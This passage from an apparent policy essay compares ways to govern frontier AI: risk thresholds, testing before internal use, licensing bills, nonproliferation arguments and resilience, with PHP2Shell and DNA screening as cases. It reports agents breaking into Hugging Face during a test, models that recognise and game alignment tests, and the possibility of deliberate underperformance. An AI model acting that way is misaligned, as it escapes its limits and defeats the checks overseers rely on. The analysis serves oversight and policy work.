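| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
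| 10 November | The company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The 9 November statement comes from the model's *system card*, the document where a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. It doesn't contradict the statement made a day later, because a company can expect the pace of its research to double before any single model shows this in a test.

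Acting on expectations is the right approach for a capability-triggered risk. Benchmark trends show the results of past research, so a developer that waits for them will always be somewhat late. But an expectation is harder to check than a test result. Anthropic didn't state which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR's list of redacted evidence includes forecasts for future models. An evaluator who has seen the forecasts should at least publish a verdict on whether they support the decision.

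The decision's practical effect is also unclear. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. A threshold that leads to closer monitoring is useful, but it restricts development much less than one that stops the next training run.

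### What testers can miss

Testers look for threats that somebody has thought of, and nobody can set a threshold for an ability they haven't imagined. ExploitGym was designed to measure how well OpenAI's agents could hack, but the agents also built a message board inside a package service. Red teams and open-ended monitoring can find some of these surprises.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

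A passed test can be nearly worthless as evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would misbehave if it detected no oversight, and a series of tests would catch such a model 90 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But if a misbehaving model would recognise the tests 80 per cent of the time and behave well, the tests would catch it only 18 per cent of the time. A pass would then lower the chance from 10 per cent to just over 8. A model could also hide a dangerous skill by failing on purpose, which is harder to detect than a refusal.

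Tests also become less informative as models improve. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests of research ability had begun to *saturate* by August, meaning that scores were too high to capture further improvement. The company therefore became less confident in its assessment of the pace of research.

When tests no longer separate one model from the next, the developer has to rely more on judgement. Anthropic's February risk report used a staff survey, and METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. The criticism didn't produce a precise alternative figure, but it showed why outside reviewers need to see the reasoning as well as the score.

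### Testing before internal use

Testing a model shortly before release is too late if the danger arises inside the company. Anthropic's August risk report included an unreleased model, called Model 2, that scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares this with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had tested only the models it was about to release, it would have missed the one most relevant to this risk.

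The same gap affected estimates of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that legislators limit how fast AI can improve itself and require risk assessment, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

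The 90-day period seems much more useful than the 14-day one. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, which fits only within the longer period. Two weeks is enough to run benchmarks and a short red-team exercise, and possibly to catch an obvious problem, but it is too short for a trial with novices or an assessment by outsiders who are new to the company's data. Evaluators who are already embedded could work faster, and Anthropic plans to give several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

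Developers could also start preparing tests before training ends. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be, so a developer could use it to decide which tests to prepare. Otherwise, preparation might take up much of a 14-day wait.

Waiting to use a model for research does not address other dangers from internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule like Anthropic's would have allowed the agents to run at that stage. The wait is also voluntary, so a company that fears losing its lead can shorten it.

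### Why the benefits office needs a different test

Testing a model measures a large part of the danger from a capability-triggered risk. It measures much less of the risk that a system will wrongly refuse people benefits, because the error rate depends on where people use the system, as with the sepsis tool.

Suppose a model makes errors on 1 per cent of ordinary claims and 10 per cent of claims from people with two part-time jobs. It gets 1.45 per cent of claims wrong in a district where 5 per cent of claimants have two such jobs, and 3.7 per cent wrong in a district where 30 per cent do. If caseworkers in the first district catch four errors in five, and those in the second accept every recommendation, the final error rates are 0.29 and 3.7 per cent. The second district's rate is almost 13 times as high, although the model and its test score are the same in both.

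Before release, a tester doesn't know which kind of district will use the model or how many claims it will decide, and the developer may not know either.

Other harms appear only when many people use a system for a long time. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing models in isolation is not enough, and want auditors to cover "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. A test before release can still find a general weakness, such as poor arithmetic or bias against disabled claimants, which the developer can fix once for everybody. But a welfare office will learn more about its own error rate by checking a random sample of a few hundred of its decisions than from any score in a system card.

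## Licensing and the power to block a release

In the United States, outside testers can warn the public about a model, but the developer decides whether to release it. A *licence* moves that decision to a public authority. The developer may not train, use or release a model that the law covers until the authority agrees, and the authority can later withdraw its permission.

### How a licence works

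Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes most of the parts that a licence for frontier AI would need:

1. The developer applies before training. It submits a *safety case*, a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear plant does.
2. The authority sets conditions, such as protecting the model's weights against theft by criminals or foreign states.
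3. Inspectors check compliance, for example by comparing a data centre's records with the training runs the developer has declared.
4. Before release, the authority looks at independent test results. It can approve the model, ask for more tests or safeguards, or refuse.
5. If the developer breaks the conditions or new evidence appears, the authority withdraws the licence.

Belfield would also allow only compliant companies to acquire the large numbers of advanced chips needed for frontier training. A developer that ignored the system would then struggle to train its next model.

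Other instruments look similar on paper, but they have a different default:

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What happens if the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the authority about itself or its model | The release goes ahead |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results | The release goes ahead |
| Power to block | Stop if the authority orders it to | The release goes ahead |
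| Licence | Get permission first | The release waits |

If 15 new models are due this year and an authority has the staff to examine only ten in time, a power to block lets the other five reach the public unexamined, while a licensing requirement holds them back even if they are harmless. The two powers also differ when a model's danger is uncertain. When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for weapons advice, a licensing authority could have refused the model on that ground alone. An authority with only a power to block would have had to argue that the model was dangerous.

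The EU already has the power to block a general-purpose model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

### From a 2023 paper to the bills in Congress

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an influential case for regulating frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They saw three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people are using it, and capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show governments what developers are doing, and enforcement, which could include requiring a licence to release or even develop a frontier model.

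Belfield developed the idea a year later, explicitly assuming that ever-larger training runs would keep driving progress. He wrote that large efficiency gains would make his proposals much less compelling. This is now a serious problem for licensing by training size. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Most American proposals of 2026 would not require a licence. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint that OpenAI published the same week. The blueprint would make testing before release compulsory but would not let the evaluator stop the release.

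Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against that provision.

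In July the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill and says it resulted from criticism of the earlier draft. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same month. It would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models.

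Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a third approach, which combines a duty of care with a power to block releases. Rozen reported for Reuters that the commerce secretary could also send government auditors to test companies' products. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a company could challenge a block in federal court, and that the senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

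| Proposal | Models or developers covered | What triggers an intervention | Government's main power | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Breaking the act's safety requirements | Fines | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act took its place |
| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspending development, internal use or release | With two House committees since 23 July |
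| AI Kill Switch Act | The most advanced systems | A system that could cause catastrophic harm | Ordering emergency action | Introduced in July |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | A judgement that a model is unsafe | Blocking a release | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |

None of these is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act is pending in committee (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). As of 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

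### The FRONTIER Act licenses the inspector

The FRONTIER Act does contain a licence, but the developer doesn't need it. The organisations that check the developers do.

Each of the largest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organisation* to judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit an assessment plan. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and a final one lasting up to 90 days, renewable only on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

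These orders could cover development and internal use as well as release, a considerable advantage over the Senate draft as journalists have described it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a power over releases alone would not have covered that test. An emergency order would have been too slow to prevent the break-in, which took days, but it could have barred OpenAI from restarting the tests until it fixed its controls.

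The developer would choose and pay its own verifier. King argues that competition would reward good work because no company wants a slow or incompetent reviewer, but a company may also want a lenient one. The bill's main protection is that a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. That gives the verifier a good reason to report problems. The threat of a lawsuit would add little incentive, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

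A more basic weakness is the standard verifiers would apply. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefit and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose three months of extra work would cost $5 billion in delayed benefits and cut the chance of disaster to 1 per cent. The expected harm would fall by $90 billion, so the delay is worthwhile, but the bill's definition doesn't take it into account. The regulations should fill this gap by requiring verifiers to compare releasing the model now with releasing it after a fix.

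King points out two gaps in the bill's coverage. First, a company counts among the largest only if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so a start-up that spends $15 billion before selling anything would not be subject to the verifier. Second, officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it, even though the computation needed to train a model to a given ability keeps falling. Because emergency orders apply only to models above the threshold, the Secretary could not use one against a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

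### What a refusal buys

Refusing a release only delays access to a capability, because somebody else will eventually publish a model that has it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should use the time before that happens, called the adaptation buffer, to prepare, and not expect to keep the capability scarce.

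*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the buffer exists. As training becomes more efficient, more actors can afford a given level of performance, but the biggest spenders also get better performance for their money. So they tend to discover new capabilities first, and others reach them later. But the buffer can be much shorter than the time small developers need to catch up, because it ends as soon as one company pays for a large training run and publishes the weights.

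*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, estimates that open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed models by about three months overall. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the gap was at most a few months. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither the overall estimates nor the cybersecurity one measures the lag in the skills needed to make a pathogen.

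To estimate what such a delay is worth, take the 20 attackers from before, each with a 1 per cent chance of success per year. Suppose they could use the new model as soon as it came out, and that a new defence would stop them completely once it was ready. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds before then:

| Time needed to build the defence | Immediate release | Refusal, with a 3-month lag | Refusal, with a 6.5-month lag |
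|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 18% | 14% | 9% |
| 24 months | 33% | 30% | 25% |

A three-month refusal lowers the risk by roughly three to five percentage points in every row, but it removes the danger only when the defence is quick to build.

Even a five-point reduction in the chance of disaster can justify delaying a useful model. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, avoiding a 5 per cent chance of it is worth $50 billion. If the model brings $100 billion of benefit a year, waiting three months costs $25 billion. But suppose the developer can run the model on its own servers with safeguards that stop 16 of the 20 attackers. Refusing that release would avoid only about a 1 per cent chance of disaster, worth $10 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting. An authority might therefore reasonably allow a hosted release but refuse publication of the weights,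 since anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards.

The real delay could be longer or shorter than the measured lag. A capability may exist inside a company for weeks before release, which gives defenders extra time if the company tells them. A refusal can also slow competitors that would otherwise have trained their models on the refused model's answers. But if the authority approves a rival's equally capable model a month later, the delay is only a month. Theft of the weights could end the delay immediately, so security conditions belong in the licence.

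### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can use the buffer to give defenders early access. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access.

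The approach suits software because one company can repair a flaw for all its customers, but the customers still have to install the repair. Suppose the maker needs four weeks to fix a flaw, and each week after that a tenth of the hospitals still exposed install the update. After three months, 39 per cent of hospitals are still exposed, and after six and a half months, 8 per cent are. These periods are the two estimates of the open-weight lag, so the difference between them matters a great deal.

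In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often lack the capacity to defend themselves. They are right, because a hospital with no security staff gains little from early access to a model. It needs a supplier or a public agency to do the security work.

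Project Glasswing was voluntary, and Anthropic chose the participants. A licence could require that only defenders have access for an initial period, and let officials decide who qualifies. That would help a small open-source project or a foreign hospital that the developer had overlooked, though it would also let officials grant valuable access as a favour.

### The case against nonproliferation

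*Nonproliferation* means limiting how many actors can obtain a powerful capability. Kapoor and Narayanan argue from several separate premises that it should not be the main defence against AI misuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan begin with the lack of a physical bottleneck. Governments can enforce nuclear nonproliferation, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The techniques for building AI, however, are well known, and adversaries can match the leading models within months. The best reply is that training needs advanced chips. Belfield notes that only one to three companies worldwide carry out many of the steps in making those chips, whereas each of the goods on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That bottleneck helps a government find and license the first developers of a capability, but it is little use afterwards, because copying the weights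 doesn't require a chip factory. On this premise, governments can delay the spread of a capability, as Kapoor and Narayanan's opponents argue, but cannot control it permanently.

Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single point of control. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more. This is a decisive argument against relying on licences alone, but it doesn't show that a licence makes a society with good defences less safe. If a licence delays half of all attacks until a defence is ready, and other measures stop half of the rest, the two together prevent more harm than either alone. A government might still treat the licence as an excuse to spend less on hospitals and laboratories, so legislators should fund licensing and these other defences at the same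 time.

Their third worry is that a government that decides which models the public may use can punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favours. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the federal government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a sign that this is already happening. But that example also supports a narrow statute, because officials made the designation without any licensing law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give written reasons, bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing, defend it in court and report to Congress. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a company on other grounds, as they did with Anthropic, which leaves a large gap in the protection.

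Kapoor and Narayanan also expect controls to escalate. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. They cite a 1995 bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet, and the federal government's attempts in the same decade to restrict encryption software. Congress narrowed the bill before passing it, and courts and later administrations rolled back the encryption controls. Both examples show that democracies can reverse such restrictions, although the encryption dispute took years.

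How far controls escalate depends mostly on their purpose. A government that wants to deny everyone a capability permanently will always find another gap to close, while one that wants to give defenders three months to prepare can stop once it has covered the few developers at the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan fairly ask supporters of restrictions to state where they would stop. A licensing law could set these limits by listing the dangerous capabilities it covers, capping the length of any refusal, and including its own expiry date.

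The last premise concerns fairness. Restricting releases burdens companies and ordinary users who have harmed nobody, because of what criminals might do. The users' loss is real and is the main reason to keep a refusal short. Developers have a weaker complaint. An engineer who wants to run a reactor has harmed nobody either, but still needs a licence because an accident would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The complaint is weaker still when a developer's own agents break into another company's servers, because the harm then comes from the developer's own system and not from somebody else's crime.

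For that reason, internal deployment and security are the strongest grounds for a licence. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections mainly concern misuse by outsiders and public access. Requiring a developer to contain its agents and protect its weights doesn't take a product away from anyone. The requirement is useful even if a rival publishes an equally capable model three months later, because the developer's next model will be more capable.

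Kapoor and Narayanan are less opposed to a delay than their general argument suggests. They accept that tests before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and they rank voluntary tests low on their scale of extraordinary measures. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a delay should be mandatory. A voluntary delay doesn't restrict anyone who objects to it, but this also lets the least careful developer opt out.

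### Why a model licence does little for the benefits office

A licence works best when a few decisions by a few developers control most of the danger. The harm from wrong benefit decisions, however, depends on millions of uses, most of which happen after an official has approved the underlying model. Like a tester before release, the official can't foresee the conditions in each district.

Refusing the licence would not help much either, because the welfare office could choose another approved model with the same error rate, or a simple statistical program too small to need a licence. Withdrawing a licence after the system is in use is worse, because it also stops the correct decisions. If a national system decides a million claims and gets 20,000 wrong, shutting it down interrupts 980,000 correct decisions, and many of those claimants need the money that month.

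The FRONTIER Act avoids this misuse of licensing. Like California's SB 53, it defines catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or property damage from a single incident, so wrongful refusals would never trigger an emergency order. It leaves states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI, so a state that wants fewer wrongful refusals can regulate the welfare office directly.

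## Resilience: strengthening defences outside the model

A state that regulates a welfare office directly can reduce wrongful refusals of benefits whichever AI model the office uses. Governments can likewise protect hospitals, power grids and laboratories by strengthening whatever a faulty system or an AI-assisted attacker would damage.

Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, describe four ways to govern a new technology. Risk analysis estimates the size of a danger and reduces it to an acceptable level. Precaution holds a technology back until someone shows that it is safe. Liability makes people pay for harm they cause. They define resilience, the fourth, as "the capacity of a system to recover after harm has occurred". Some resilience tools, such as post-market monitoring and compulsory periodic reviews, are procedures for noticing harm early. Others, such as stockpiles, back-up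 systems and kill switches, limit the damage.

Kapoor and Narayanan's first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses "resilience" more broadly, to include making harm less likely when a shock comes, such as the theft of a model's weights. They cite Marchant and Stevens for the view that acting before harm occurs suits AI poorly. But Marchant and Stevens's 2017 article adds that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. An engineered epidemic would be both, so the article supports putting resilience first much more strongly for benefits software than for pathogens.

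### Three places to intervene

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ask in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* what society can still do once a capability exists and people have it. They take this approach partly because training keeps getting cheaper, so a government that tried to control the capabilities themselves would have to supervise ever smaller developers.

Harm from AI follows a chain in their framework: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Licences and model safeguards act on the first two steps. What Bernardi and colleagues call *adaptation* acts on the other three. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid:

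| Type of adaptation | What it reduces | Examples for the power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Initial harm, here a power cut | Using AI to find and repair software flaws; sharing information about attacks |
| Remedy | Later damage, such as deaths in hospitals | Back-up generators; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

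The expected damage each year is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the damage per success. In an invented example, ten attempts a year with a 10 per cent success rate and $500 million of damage per success give an expected damage of $500 million a year. Halving all three numbers reduces this to an eighth, $62.5 million, so several mediocre measures can together provide a good defence.

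Combining resilience measures works less well if they share a weakness. If a hospital's back-up generators run on the same faulty software as the grid, one attack can disable both.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan would do

Kapoor and Narayanan sort resilience measures into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, including the free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, through research on AI risks, transparency requirements, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
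3. Preparing for particular harms, with early-warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.
4. Spreading AI and control over it, by promoting competition and open model releases, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators instead of one.

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies, which will help however AI develops. The fourth group helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

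That caution is right, but some of these measures are much easier to reverse than others. A government can merge two regulators if having both turns out to be a mistake, but it can't recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

The first three groups are easier to support, though they still need money that could go elsewhere. They also overlap with instruments often presented as alternatives to resilience. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to be transparent, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Someone who favours resilience therefore has no reason to oppose every rule aimed at capable models.

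### How PHP got its patch

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers rushed out fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on somebody else's server. The repair had four stages:

| Stage | Who had to act | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaws | Auditors and PHP's developers | First signs of one in 2024; a working attack 12 days into a new audit in 2026 |
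| Fixing them | PHP's small security team | Stalled work since 2024, then ten weeks as the top priority |
| Distributing the fix | Large web hosts and the distributors who package PHP | Began before the public release on 21 October |
| Installing it | Everyone who runs PHP on a server | Unfinished at the end of October |

While fixing another fault found in a 2024 audit funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its memory if a request reached the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. Nobody could show how to exploit this. The security firm Calif began a new audit under an OpenAI programme on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

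The security team had considered several fixes before then. One would have broken older programs, another would have given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third would have forced changes on thousands of extensions. The team decided by consensus and feared shipping the wrong choice, so work repeatedly stopped and restarted. The Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, calls the delay "a structural failure" and also blames a lack of resources. AI-assisted research has added to the team's workload. Between July and October the team worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

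The distribution plan was to give the largest hosts the fix before attackers learned the details. This worked until 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online with an exaggerated severity score. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward a day, to 21 October, although distributors were still packaging the fix.

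Updating PHP was the only complete protection, as Barnes (2026) explained in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. Installing the update depended on millions of people who may never have thought about PHP. Operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

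Some could not get an official fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 or earlier. The security practitioner Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and company appliances, though he considered these low risk unless they were exposed to untrusted networks.

### Preparation and luck

Attackers started before the defenders had finished. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The defence was still disruptive, because Japanese banks went offline during the scare.

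Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. He credited early distribution to large hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Much of the internet was still vulnerable. A few days later Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described a new exploit that "ravages servers". This description is hard to reconcile with the calmer October reports.

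The first repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches corrected the October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw became public two days after the October release, but PHP didn't patch it until 19 November, so attackers had almost four weeks to study it before there was an official fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

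Two other cases from 2026 suggest that PHP's users were lucky. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that in July attackers began using a flaw in WordPress, a program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its makers released the fix, before most administrators had read the warning.

One hosting company saw attempts to exploit a flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web hosting, about 64 days before the public warning, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). Recovery was faster, with the number of internet addresses that were probably compromised falling from 44,000 on 30 April to about 2,000 on 4 May as large providers finished patching, according to webhosting.today's *CVE-2026-41940 live* (2026). But a patch doesn't retrieve data that an intruder has already copied.

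### An order for synthetic DNA

In biology the defended point can be a company that makes DNA to order. Scientists use such companies every day, and someone trying to build a virus from its genetic sequence may need one too. A supplier that screens its orders goes through four steps:

1. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason for the order.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
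3. If there is a match, an expert looks at it. Many matches are innocent, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones and vaccine researchers need parts of real viruses.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information, or refuses and alerts the authorities.

In practice the protection has been patchy. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. An update then caught nearly all the designs most likely to work, but, as with PHP, every supplier has to install it.

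The law had large gaps too. A 2024 American framework told scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. It relied on grant conditions, so it didn't cover people spending their own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan were still calling for better screening in their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also wanted governments to track access to dangerous materials and to ask trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

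A DNA supplier can screen an order quickly before shipping it, but getting every supplier to screen takes longer. Expert review costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less, and a legal duty to screen would remove that advantage only in the countries that adopt it. New legislation is also slow, as the amendments to the EU's AI Act showed. Even if every supplier screened its orders, people with laboratory machines that print DNA wouldn't have to place one.

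### Enough defenders, early enough

Resilience succeeds if enough defenders are protected before capable attackers arrive. In an invented example, a million websites share a flaw. Large hosts manage 700,000 of them and need a week to patch them. The owners of the other 300,000 patch a tenth of their still-exposed sites each week.

| Attackers are ready | Sites exposed if hosts patch before the release | Sites exposed if hosts start on release day |
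|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes after the release | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 weeks after | 197,000 | 197,000 |
| 12 weeks after | 85,000 | 85,000 |

Early distribution helps enormously against fast attackers, like those who exploited WordPress, but not against slow ones. After the first week, the number of exposed sites depends entirely on owners who are slow to act. Even after twelve weeks, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with the leading ones, 85,000 sites are still exposed. Free technical help would probably do more for those sites than a stronger warning.

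How many defenders are enough depends on the harm. If each exposed website loses only its own data, protecting 95 per cent of them prevents about 95 per cent of the damage. With a pathogen, a single gap may be all an attacker needs. If 95 of 100 DNA suppliers screen perfectly, an attacker who picks one at random gets through one time in 20, but an attacker who knows which five don't screen can order from one of them. Average coverage can therefore make a society look much safer than it is.

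Resilience suits harms that grow with use because partial protection is still valuable and defenders can learn as they go. In the earlier example, wrong refusals in the national benefits system did $20 million of harm. Suppose the office had to keep paying people until their appeals were decided, and this reduced the average harm per wrong refusal from $1,000 to $200. The total would fall to $4 million with the same software and error rate. The office would also pay some ineligible people, but it could estimate that cost and adjust the rule.

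Resilience also reaches a capability-triggered risk if the attacker has to pass a point that somebody defends, as with a checkpoint for nuclear material. A patched server still resists attack after a model's weights become public, whereas a licence has by then lost most of its effect. But if a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the defence has to be nearly complete.

### Why governments underinvest

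Kapoor and Narayanan offer a mostly political explanation for why governments haven't given resilience priority, despite its usefulness. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, and many people find it morally satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. Resilience, by contrast, needs legislators to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals, schools and local offices to change what they do. They think the American government has become bad at such work after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to veto decisions. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency and audits.

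This explanation is convincing, but it poses a problem for a strategy that depends on resilience. If governments are poor at building defences, the defences may not be ready when a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point when they warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may be forced into more onerous and less effective restrictions.

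Bernardi and colleagues list requirements that are less specific to the United States: people have to agree that a danger exists and know what to do about it, institutions need enough staff and money, and countries have to coordinate. Societies can take decades to act even after a danger is widely understood, as they did with smoking. That delay killed many people but still left time to reduce later deaths. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some AI risks could do permanent damage if left unchecked even temporarily.

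PHP had a related problem, with funding rather than government procedure. Companies can use the language without paying for its upkeep, so each has a reason to let others pay. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles its security with limited time and money, as Daubois (2026) explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* a week before the emergency. Public money paid for the audit that led to the first clue, but the team still lacked the resources to finish the repair promptly. Paying a few more maintainers in 2024 might well have cost less than the emergency work in 2026.

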